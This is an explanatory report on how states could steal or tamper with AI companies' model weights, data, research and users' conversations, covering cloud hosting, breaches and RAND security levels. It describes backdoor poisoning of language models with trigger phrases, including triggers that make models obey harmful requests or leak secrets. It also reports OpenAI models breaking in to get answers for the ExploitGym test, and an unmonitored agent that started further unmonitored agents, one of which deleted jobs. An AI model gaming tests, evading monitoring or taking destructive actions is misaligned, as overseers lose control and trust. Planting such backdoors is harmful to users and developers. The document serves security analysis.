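After Apple announced its design, the software developer Willison (2024) asked how a company could ensure that "privacy isn't broken by a future code change". The same problem arises whenever a customer holds the key but the provider writes the software that uses it.

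Suppose the Lyon firm keeps its master key in its own office but uses Google's ordinary storage service. Google could change the service so that it saved a readable copy whenever an engineer opened the design file. The firm's key server would keep approving requests because the requests would not have changed, so holding the key does not protect the firm against this. Amazon promises that only staff in the EU can deploy updates to its European cloud, which limits who could make such a change there.

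Encrypting the file before upload does not always solve the problem either. If the firm encrypts files with a program on Google's website, the firm's computers download that program again each time, and Google could send a version that leaks the key. To avoid this, the firm would need encryption software from someone else, ideally with public source code, and would have to control when it installed new versions.

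With confidential computing, the provider could no longer change the software inside the protected machine without the firm knowing. An update changes the software's measurement, and the firm's key server would not send the key until the firm approved the new version. But somebody at the firm would have to examine the update, and few engineering companies employ anyone who could find a well-hidden flaw. The firm also could not refuse updates for long, because many of them fix flaws that attackers already know about.

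Apple's Private Cloud Compute makes it harder for a government to have Apple secretly spy on one user. Apple publishes every version of the software, and iPhones will not send data to a server running a version that is not in the public log. Apple therefore could not send only that user's requests to an unpublished version. It would have to publish the altered software, which researchers could inspect, or hide a flaw in the version that everyone uses. Either would carry a serious risk of discovery.

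However, Apple also writes the iPhone software that checks the log, so a state could order Apple to change the phone's software. That state would then have little need to attack the servers, because the phone already holds the user's messages in readable form.

The Lyon firm could avoid much of the problem by writing a small program, running it in a protected machine and encrypting everything else before upload. It would then have few updates from Google to examine, but it would still need firmware from the chip maker. In August 2026, Intel issued updates for high-severity flaws in TDX, some of which could expose information (Intel, 2026). A customer that distrusted Intel would have had to choose between installing Intel's new code and keeping code with known flaws.

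## What a state could take or alter in AI training and data infrastructure

An AI company has to decrypt its most valuable files whenever it uses them. These files and the knowledge behind them vary greatly in size, from a finished model that may take up a terabyte to the idea that made it better than its rivals, which may be only a few sentences long. They also vary greatly in how many people can access them.

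### Model weights

An AI company keeps its models' weights in cloud storage, along with checkpoints, the partly trained versions it saves during training in case a machine fails. To answer users, it loads a copy of the weights into the memory of every group of chips that runs the model, so a popular model's weights may be on thousands of machines in several countries. Few employees need to copy the weight files, which makes them easier to guard than most of what the company owns.

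Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a state that stole the weights could use the model immediately, or train it further, without doing its own research. It could remove the model's safeguards, and the developer would not see how anyone used the copy. But the state would need enough advanced chips to run the model, and its copy would fall behind as the developer released newer models.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A connection that carries one gigabit a second would move it in about 2.2 hours. A thief who kept to 10 megabits a second, to hide the copying among ordinary traffic, would need about nine days.

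| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-weight model | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9 days |
| Training text of 15 trillion tokens | 60 terabytes | 5.6 days | 1.5 years |
| An insight in a 2,000-character message | 2 kilobytes | Under a millisecond | 1.6 milliseconds |

Real intrusions have lasted much longer than nine days. The hackers who stole Microsoft's signing key could read some mailboxes for at least six weeks, and Salt Typhoon stayed in one network for more than three years. A thief could also compress the weights, with some loss of quality, or send them over several connections at once. A model's size therefore protects it only if the company limits how much data can leave its systems or has someone watching for unusual flows.

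A foreign state would probably target an engineer's login or the control plane, because the storage system would then decrypt the weights for it. A host state could instead pressure the people who run a data centre on its territory.

### Training data

A language model first learns from text, which developers measure in tokens (words or parts of words). At four bytes each, 15 trillion tokens take up 60 terabytes. Much of this text comes from the public web, so a state could collect it without stealing anything. The state would learn more from a company's rules for choosing and cleaning the text, and from the examples that doctors, lawyers and programmers write to teach the model. These rules and examples take up far less space than the text. Data engineers and researchers work with them every day, and outside suppliers often hold copies.

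One of these suppliers, Mercor, recruits experts to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It confirmed a breach in spring 2026, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). The hacking group TeamPCP had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that developers use to connect programs to AI services. The altered versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but they collected passwords and cloud keys from the machines that ran them, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

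The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor. About three terabytes were video interviews and identity documents, according to court filings and the hackers' own claims, so the total is a poor measure of how much the AI companies lost. The Next Web reported that the breach may have exposed how those companies select and label data and plan their training. Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects.

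A state that wanted this material could use the same route without attacking an AI company. One supplier might hold the methods of several competing AI companies. RAND's experts thought that even amateurs could carry out attacks through the open-source software that most AI development depends on.

### Code and algorithmic insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as the new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They cite research showing that between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a company whose methods are a year out of date needs almost three times as much computing power for the same result. Insights are therefore especially valuable to China, because American export controls make it hard for China to buy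 the best chips.

Some insights take tens of thousands of lines of code to put into practice, while others can be explained in a few sentences. Participants in RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Limiting outgoing data would not prevent this kind of leak.

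Insights are also spread across many more places than weights are. The same training method may exist in code on a cloud server, a document on a researcher's laptop, a discussion in the company's chat system and the memories of dozens of people, since engineers often need to know it to do their jobs. Outsiders can sometimes work out part of a method from a model's answers and speed, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign.

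A state that steals a training method, rather than a single model, can use it to improve every model it trains afterwards. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to make a model more helpful. Anyone who had stolen this technique before it was published could have applied it to each new model they built. But using a stolen method also takes chips, data and good engineers. A small state without them might do better to sell the method to a larger one.

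A state's best route is usually through people, as RAND's experts feared. The attack vectors that RAND added in 2026 include drawing information out of employees in conversation, approaching former employees, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Former employees still know how a model works after the company cancels their logins. To take a large body of code, a state would need someone who can copy files, as Linwei Ding did at Google, or a way into the company's systems.

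In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). In April 2023 executives told employees and the board about the breach, but they did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners.

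The hacker was apparently not working for a foreign government, according to Fortune (2024). But GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us* describes some employees' worry that if a private individual could get in, foreign adversaries could too. Their worry was reasonable, because a state looking for insights would have wanted the same messages, and strong protection for the weights would not have kept it from reading them.

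### Users' conversations

If engineers at the Lyon firm ask a chatbot to check the stress calculations for a new part, the company behind the chatbot receives a piece of the design. A state can learn from conversations like this what a firm is building or what an official is worried about. The AI company normally stores them in a cloud. Some of its support and safety staff may be able to read them, and it may pass some to suppliers for analysis. The company's home state can often use a legal order to get a chosen person's conversations. Other states have to break in, and suppliers can be an easier target than the AI company.

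Fireworks AI, which helps more than 10,000 customers run AI models, had two breaches in October 2026. In the first, which it discovered on 6 October, hackers used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts. In a limited number of these, the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). (A "secret" here is a password or key that programs use to log in.)

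The second breach began on 23 October at an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the next day the intruder used the provider to reach those machines and ran a program that exposed more customer data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach included tens of thousands of files.

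Investigators blamed the first breach on a criminal group that steals for money. Greig describes the second as the work of criminals too, although Fireworks did not say who was responsible. But Google's investigators, whom Greig cites, found that some criminal groups now concentrate on breaking in, then hand the access to others, who resell it. A state could be among the buyers, and the victim would see only an ordinary crime.

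Fireworks found no evidence that prompts or answers had leaked from its live services (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). But one customer, the document-software company Notion, had also used Fireworks to classify how people used its AI features. The hackers got chat transcripts from fewer than 1 per cent of Notion's workspaces (Arghire, 2026, *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*). They probably took the transcripts from files Fireworks had stored for this analysis.

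Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, suffered more serious consequences. It had given Fireworks a key to a store of "traces", records of its coding agents' work that Cursor was allowed to use for training models. An attacker obtained the key and copied traces. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* explains that a few of the traces contained login credentials, which let the attacker into other services that Cursor used. There the attacker found archived source code and customer support emails.

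On 29 October the attacker used another stolen credential to put altered copies of an Anthropic programming add-on on the server that supplied it to Cursor's users. Up to 5,000 users may have received one before Cursor removed them about 11 hours later. Cursor says the attacker never reached the system it uses to ship its own software. But a key that could only read old training data had led to malicious software on programmers' computers. An intelligence service might want access to those computers more than the data, since the programmers may work for companies it is interested in.

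### Unpublished research results

AI companies now make discoveries that a state might want for its own operations. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the American government's new post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers.

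OpenAI and Anthropic named no algorithm and will not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). They have also restricted access to the findings (The Rupture Brief, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always*). On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if an attack would take a great deal of time or computing power, but the public lacks the information to tell.

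Depending on which algorithms are weak, a stolen method might let a state read traffic it had recorded years earlier, or forge the signatures that computers use to recognise genuine software. Even the name of a weak algorithm would help, because a foreign service could then set its own mathematicians and AI models to work on it.

The American government already has the findings because the companies reported them. Another state would have to recruit one of the few people who know the details, or break into one of the companies or an American agency. The findings may fit in a short document, so limits on the volume of outgoing data would give little protection. A state that stole the unreleased models instead might be able to use them to find the weaknesses again.

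The value of this secret will probably fall fairly quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and support the government's call for everyone to move faster. Two companies also found weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third might do the same. But many organisations will take much longer to switch, and switching does not protect encrypted messages that a state has already copied.

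### Tampering with training

Someone who wants to sabotage a model, rather than steal data, may need to add only a little to its training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how much is needed. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, planted "backdoors" in language models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger.

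In one experiment, researchers trained 72 models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger phrase and behaved normally without it.

In this study, 250 malicious documents were enough to poison both the smallest models and the largest, which were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Those documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

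The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 1.7 megabytes at four bytes per token. If 250 documents were also enough for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a state could send them to the training store in under two seconds at 10 megabits a second. Copying the whole store at that speed would take a year and a half. However, the study did not test any models near that size.

Making a model write gibberish would also be of little use to an intelligence service. In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues made a model switch from English to German after a trigger, and made two existing models obey harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. The researchers did not test more complex behaviour, such as an AI agent that does harm only in certain circumstances, which might take more poisoned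 examples to produce.

The study also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. It did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, and it describes earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. The study therefore shows that planting a simple backdoor takes few documents, but not that a state could control a finished commercial model this way.

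Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since described a more ambitious use of poisoning, in which a model gathers its developer's secrets and sends them out when triggered. Security staff at leading AI companies told them this was a growing concern.

Anyone can publish poisoned documents on the web and hope that an AI company collects them. A state that could write to the company's training store could add the documents after the company had filtered its data, place them near the end of training so that little clean text followed, and delete them afterwards. It could also alter the smaller sets of examples that companies use in later training, which often come from contractors. That would probably be more useful, because the poison would have to survive less further training.

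A company can guard against some tampering by recording a digital fingerprint of its approved data and checking the data against it before training. The check would catch later changes, but not documents poisoned before the company approved them.

Tampering with a widely used source of data or models would be even more effective, because many companies would download the altered files. Hugging Face runs a popular site for sharing models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (July 2026) reported that an intruder had accessed some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models or datasets.

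Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's own models had broken in while looking for the answers to a test called ExploitGym. The case shows that a skilled attack on AI data need not come from a government.

A state could also interfere with training. Training a large model takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months, controlled by the company's training code and the systems that assign work to machines. A few engineers can change that code, and the cloud provider's control plane manages the machines it runs on. Someone with either kind of access could save extra checkpoints, plant a hidden behaviour or introduce small errors that make the model worse. Machines often fail in runs of this size, so the engineers might blame the errors on faulty hardware.

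Sabotage does not give a state a model of its own, so it is mainly useful to a state that wants to delay a rival. The state where the data center is located could stop training by cutting off the electricity, but the company would know at once.

### Copying a model through its answers

A company can also imitate a rival's model by asking it an enormous number of questions and training its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it on their own models. In their September 2026 advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of using distillation against American developers.

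The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies used intermediaries called "transfer stations" to get around bans on users in China, shared premium subscriptions among teams, and switched automatically to another route when a developer blocked them. The agencies wrote that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than that the government directed it.

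Copying a model's answers is cheap compared with an intelligence operation. At an illustrative price of $20 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $200,000, a fifth of the maximum RAND assumes a crime syndicate would spend on one operation. The text would take up about 40 gigabytes, far less than the weights of a large model. The copier doesn't have to recruit a spy or use up a zero-day exploit, and loses some accounts if the developer notices.

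It is less clear how much the Chinese companies gained. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' AI development and say it has made training much faster and cheaper. But some details in their advisory are inconsistent. For example, it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out later in 2025. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success at least partly to advances in algorithms, including distillation. Another model's answers are probably most useful to a company that already has skilled researchers.

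Distillation reduces the value of stealing a model that is already for sale. The imitation may be worse than the original, but the copier can design it for its own chips and improve it as new versions of the original come out. A state whose companies can do this has less reason to risk an important source or a secret tool to get the weights.

A state has just as much reason to break in for things that a public chatbot cannot provide. Outsiders cannot query an unreleased model, such as those that found the cryptographic weaknesses. They also cannot use the chatbot's answers to obtain other people's conversations or the code that trained it, and distillation does not let them alter the original model.

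The agencies advise developers to watch for suspicious accounts and to subtly change the answers they give to suspected copiers. This is a mild form of data poisoning, and it would leave copiers unsure which answers to trust. If these defences work well, stealing the weights will become more attractive again.

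## Whether an AI company can be more secure than its cloud provider

Most AI companies run their models on other companies' machines, so a state that wants the weights can try to get them from those companies instead. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) that an AI company's weights can be no more secure than the companies that host them.

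Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version of the RSP in force when Habryka wrote, set voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from the company's models. Under its ASL-3 standard, the company aimed to protect its stronger models against most would-be thieves, including "corporate espionage teams", but not against states that specifically target Anthropic. Habryka pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might have espionage teams, and that they already had the machines.

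### The argument in four steps

1. Claude's weights are in many ordinary data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. The leaders of those companies can give their own people physical access to the machines.
3. A competent team with physical access can extract the weights.
4. Anthropic therefore depends on each host's honesty and defences, however well it guards its own systems.

Habryka used the regions where the cloud companies offer Claude to infer where its weights were stored. This evidence is imperfect, because a company can offer a model in one region by forwarding requests to another. But Anthropic's February 2026 risk report confirms that customers can use its main models through all three companies' clouds. Some of these companies' machines almost certainly hold copies of the weights, and the argument holds if even one host is dishonest or careless.

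An executive could get a team to the weights by having staff alter the access logs, or by having the control plane place a new copy of Claude on a machine the team had prepared. Habryka doubted that Anthropic had its own cameras in the buildings, or logs that the host could not change. Even if it did, Anthropic would struggle to check the host's claims about where the servers were.

A model's weights are usually readable in memory while it answers users. Habryka cited Anthropic and Pattern Labs' paper on confidential inference, which recommends protections that most data centres lack. The paper suggests that Anthropic's hosts lacked them too, but Anthropic could have negotiated special arrangements.

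Using several hosts makes the problem worse, because a thief needs only one copy. If each of three hosts independently has a 2 per cent chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 per cent. Habryka published the argument on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude, and guessed that Microsoft's weaker security would let in many more attackers. The Cyber Safety Review Board's findings on Microsoft's login systems give that guess some support, but they do not show how well Microsoft guards its buildings.

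Habryka did not consider it especially reckless to use these hosts. The complaint was that Anthropic had promised more protection than it could provide.

### The dispute over who is an insider

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in cloud environments as everywhere else, but that he could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant a host could not extract the weights even with an executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered that a May 2025 policy update had dealt with the concern.

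In that update, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats the ASL-3 standard covers. It defined them as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Anthropic therefore promised to resist a cloud company's executives only if they count as corporate spies rather than as insiders in this sense.

Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, argued that cloud providers are insiders. He cited CISA's broad definition of insider threats and said that anyone with authorised access poses much the same problem. He was mainly worried about terrorists getting hold of models at that level of capability, and doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners. He also thought their executives were unlikely to approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable.

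Habryka replied that everyone consulted about the policy had understood "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. He estimated that the exclusion covered perhaps 50 to 100 people on that reading, and 2,000 or 3,000 on Karnofsky's. Karnofsky's reading would also allow Anthropic to send unencrypted weights to the head of a rival company without breaking its own policy. Anthropic's explanation of the update favours Habryka's reading, because Anthropic justified the exclusion by the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model and did not mention anyone at a cloud provider.

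Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights. Habryka objected that someone could steal the weights without being authorised to access them, and that the policy defined sophisticated insiders by their access to the systems. Karnofsky then said that the term "sophisticated insiders" had made him think of people with authorised access to the weights, and he could not explain why the policy used different words.

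This answer narrowed the exclusion a good deal. Under it, an Amazon technician who can reach the machines but has no permission to open the weights would not be a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic would have promised to defend against that technician. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic kept this promise, but he did not know all the details of how it had checked its partners' security. This is hard to reconcile with Clinton's reported answer, which seemed to put the whole problem outside the policy.

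They also disagreed about motive. Habryka thought it about 50 per cent likely that at least one of the three cloud companies had a team capable of the theft, and about 6 per cent likely that one would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. As an example of how theft might pay, Habryka imagined that 30 per cent of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best AI model. If stealing Claude made Microsoft 10 percentage points more likely to have the best model, the theft would be worth 3 per cent of the share price. With a 10 per cent chance of being caught, Microsoft would gain on average unless discovery cut its value by more than 30 per cent.

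The calculation leaves out the executives' risk of prison, which would probably matter more to them than a small gain in the share price. Amazon and Google have also invested heavily in Anthropic and would be damaging their own investment. Six per cent a year therefore looks high. However, a state could gain access even if the host's executives had no motive of their own.

### Replacing the executive with a state

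A state could take the executive's place in three ways.

| What replaces the executive's order | Reaching the machines | Extracting the weights |
|---|---|---|
| A legal order to the host | Easier: managers have to cooperate or fight the order in court, and may have to keep it secret | The state can send specialists, but may lack the power to make the host tamper with its hardware |
| A recruited employee | Harder: the employee has to get past colleagues and logs without management's help | The state can supply equipment and instructions |
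| An intrusion | The intruder needs no physical access, but has to take over the host's software | Depends on what that software can read |

A cloud provider's motives matter less when it receives a legal order, because executives who would never steal from a customer may still obey a court. Such orders matter most when the provider gives a state power over an AI company that the state would otherwise lack. The United States can already send orders to Anthropic directly, so sending one to Amazon would mainly help it keep the order secret from Anthropic. But a French AI company that trains on Amazon's machines exposes itself to American orders sent to Amazon, when the United States might never have sent any to the company's own offices in Paris.

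The number of data centres also matters more when defending against states than against corporate spies. Amazon has the same executives however many buildings it owns, but each new country where it runs Claude gives another government power over the people who work in the data centres there.

A recruited employee is in a weaker position than a team with an executive's backing. A technician cannot rewrite the access logs or decide where the control plane puts Claude, and would have to find a machine already running it. But the technician may need only a few minutes alone with the server to attach a device the state has prepared. A state could also recruit the executive, which would combine the advantages of both routes.

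The 2023 theft of email from the State Department shows that an intrusion into a cloud provider can expose even a careful customer's data. But the department noticed the hackers before Microsoft did, so a customer can be better than its provider at detecting intruders if the provider gives it good logs.

### Separate buildings, protected memory and the chance of being caught

An AI company could ask its host for a building that serves no other customer. It could put its own guards and cameras inside, and far fewer of the host's staff would need to enter. This would make it much harder for an executive or a recruited technician to reach the machines unseen. The host would still supply the hardware and the control plane, and the local police could still enter with a warrant. A separate building also suits training better than serving users, because companies spread the machines that serve users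 over many regions.

Amazon runs separate clouds for secret and top-secret American government work. Anthropic serves a version of Claude there to users who have security clearances and work on approved networks. These clouds are probably among the hardest places for a foreign state to steal a model from, but they offer little protection against the American government, which decides who may access them.

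Technical protections make extraction harder for people without physical access to the servers. If Amazon's claims about its Nitro servers hold, an executive could not simply tell an administrator to copy the weights from memory. Confidential computing offers stronger protection, but researchers have broken it with cheap circuit boards, so it does not yet refute Habryka's claim about physical access.

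Anthropic also has its own controls and lists ten of them in the February report. Most restrain its staff or someone using a stolen staff login. For example, a second employee has to approve access to the weights, and users with powerful cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. A team working for the host would not need an Anthropic login. Anthropic also blocks anyone from saving weights outside its protected storage, but it does this with the cloud's policy tools, which the host writes. It limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, which would slow a thief copying the weights over the network but not one who carried them out of the building on a disk.

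The best protection against a dishonest host may therefore be the risk that one of its staff talks. If an executive needs ten people to carry out a theft, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent. Under a secret legal order, someone who talks may go to prison. If that reduced each person's chance of talking to 1 per cent, the chance of exposure would fall to about 10 per cent. These percentages are only illustrations, but a state with secrecy laws can clearly keep people quiet more effectively than an executive who promises them a bonus.

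Habryka's limit applies to weights in use on a host's machines, not to stored copies that the AI company has encrypted with its own key. The company can also run an unreleased model at one site instead of fifty.

An AI company can also easily be less secure than its cloud provider. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's second risk report, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in April to obtain a key to its models. The key let them use Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, for about two weeks. They did not get the weights, and the flaw did not involve Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A state would probably look for an opening like this before it tried to corrupt a cloud provider.

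### AI companies that own their machines

An AI company that builds its own data centres no longer has to trust a cloud provider. It chooses the guards, writes the access rules and can inspect any server. The people in the server room are then clearly insiders, because they are the company's own employees and contractors.

But the company also has to do the host's work, and an AI company a few years old would start well behind Google or Amazon. Schneier's point that most companies are safer in a cloud may apply to some AI companies too. The home state and the host state could still send orders, but the AI company would now receive them itself, so it would at least know about them and could challenge them in court.

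Many companies that own data centres also rent extra machines or sell their models through other companies' clouds. If they store the same weights in both places, they lose much of the security benefit of owning data centres.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft develop AI models as well as renting out machines, so they have a commercial reason to want a customer's weights, as Habryka feared, and engineers who could use them. This also makes them more attractive targets for states. An intruder who gained deep control of Google's cloud might reach both Google's own Gemini models and the copies of Claude that it hosts, and an engineer recruited to help steal one might also be able to help steal the other.

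Owning its machines protects a company against a dishonest host, but its own employees remain as much of a risk as before. Google hosts Gemini itself, yet one of its employees, Linwei Ding, copied its AI secrets for months.

### What Anthropic now promises about hosts

Habryka suggested three ways to fix the policy. He preferred that Anthropic make an explicit exception for the large cloud providers. Otherwise, it could replace the word "insider" or at least define it clearly. Karnofsky agreed to argue for a clarification in the next version, but also said that the policy probably contained too much specific detail.

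In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under earlier versions, the company had committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

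Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, contains no specific rule about cloud hosts. Version 2.2 required the company to document how models in a partner's environment would meet the security standard. Anthropic now promises more generally to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and to report noteworthy changes to the measures it has described. The official responsible for the policy also reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with it.

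Anthropic has not settled who counts as an insider. In the February risk report, three months after the dispute, it again said that ASL-3 covers corporate espionage but not sophisticated insiders. It defined those insiders by their access to systems that process weights, the same wording that Karnofsky had been unable to explain. The August report keeps this scope, according to the blogger's summary. In that report, Anthropic also acknowledges that its exposure grows as it uses machines from more providers, some with less mature security than others.

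One of the industry recommendations would partly solve the problem of cloud hosts that are also rivals. Anthropic recommends protecting the most capable models against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Developers bound by such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights. If Google and Microsoft joined one, Anthropic could follow its own recommendation without defending Claude against their executives.

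That exception would be reasonable if the main danger were a reckless rival, since a company under strict safety rules could do less harm with a stolen model. It would be poorly suited to state espionage, because even if Google's executives kept every promise to other AI companies, a foreign service could still recruit a Google engineer, or an official could serve the company with a secret order.

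## How far AI companies are from resisting a state, and what it would take

A company that chose its hosts perfectly could still lose its weights to a state that recruited one of its engineers or found a flaw in the company's own software. RAND's 2024 study of model weights therefore rates a company's overall protection on a scale of five security levels. A company at a given level should withstand the attacker class of the same number.

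| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Main measures it adds, in outline |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Prompt updates, sound passwords, basic logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; a second proof of identity at login; encryption |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | All copies of the weights in a few closely watched systems; far fewer people with access; a programme for spotting insiders |
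| SL4 | Standard operations of leading states | Protection for weights while in use; limits on outgoing data; much stricter control of buildings and suppliers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | Fully isolated networks; specially designed hardware; protection of the kind governments give their secrets |

Up to SL3, a company mostly has to do well what other careful firms already do. From SL4 on, researchers can no longer reach the weights from an ordinary laptop, so the company has to change how they work. The weights are also only as secure as the least protected route to them, so a copy left on a forgotten test server could expose them even if the company guarded its main store perfectly.

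### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council at the White House and has researched how well the two firms protect themselves, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

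Anthropic objected that RAND did the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a good reason to doubt the rating's precision, since an outsider cannot count how many people have access to the weights or test whether an alarm works. It is a weaker reason to think the rating is too low, because an outsider also misses faults that only staff can see.

Anthropic's own account is consistent with the rating. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers risks up to mid-July. The blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, explains that the company's protections do not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or states that use new chains of zero-days. Anthropic adds that no leading AI developer can currently stop them. RAND's third class of attacker includes insiders, so a company that does not promise to stop the most capable ones can hardly claim to have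 fully reached SL3. The exclusion for states covers only attacks that use new chains of zero-days, which leaves unclear what Anthropic expects if a state uses a stolen login, as Russia's SVR did at Microsoft.

Anthropic also expects its model weights to become harder to protect. Its models are improving faster than its defences, and it recognises that blocking distillation makes stealing the weights more attractive. It listed ten controls that protect the weights but blacked out caveats on six of them, without saying which six. Hiding known weaknesses from attackers is sensible, but it also prevents readers from judging how well the controls work.

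One incident in the August report suggests that Anthropic would not always notice an intruder. An employee whose AI use was not logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs had disappeared, and a spy would take care not to leave such a sign. The company believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this.

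Less is known about OpenAI. In April 2025, TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described a study whose researchers had heard from a former OpenAI employee about two weaknesses that would let a state steal weights. Someone had reported one of them in the company's internal chat, but OpenAI had not fixed it. OpenAI has since had more than a year and a half to fix it. The ratings in the *Financial Times* do not cover Google, which has more experience of defending itself against states than either company.

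### The SL5 draft and the isolated network

In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues set out what a company would need to reach the top level. They wrote their draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. They thank, among others, OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and the former NSA hacker Rob Joyce, who do not necessarily endorse the text.

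The draft assumes an OC5 attacker, the strongest class on RAND's scale. It covers only measures a company has to plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips. The goal is to protect a company's most capable models, the research behind them, the data that goes into them and the answers they produce.

Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company whose models do most of its AI research. Such models may be worth more to the company for internal work than for answering customers' questions, so it could afford to cut them off from the internet. Anthropic already has an internal-only model, "Model 2", which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, according to the blogger thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. But the draft design does not accommodate models that the public uses over the internet, so a company could follow all of it and still have its released models on thousands of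 rented machines with much weaker protection.

The design centres on a network with no connection to the outside world, so an intruder abroad could not log in with a stolen password or send commands through a cloud's control plane. Inside this network, the weights are kept in "weight enclaves", smaller groups of machines that run only code the company has tested and signed. Researchers may not write and run code directly in the enclaves, but they can experiment more freely in the rest of the isolated network.

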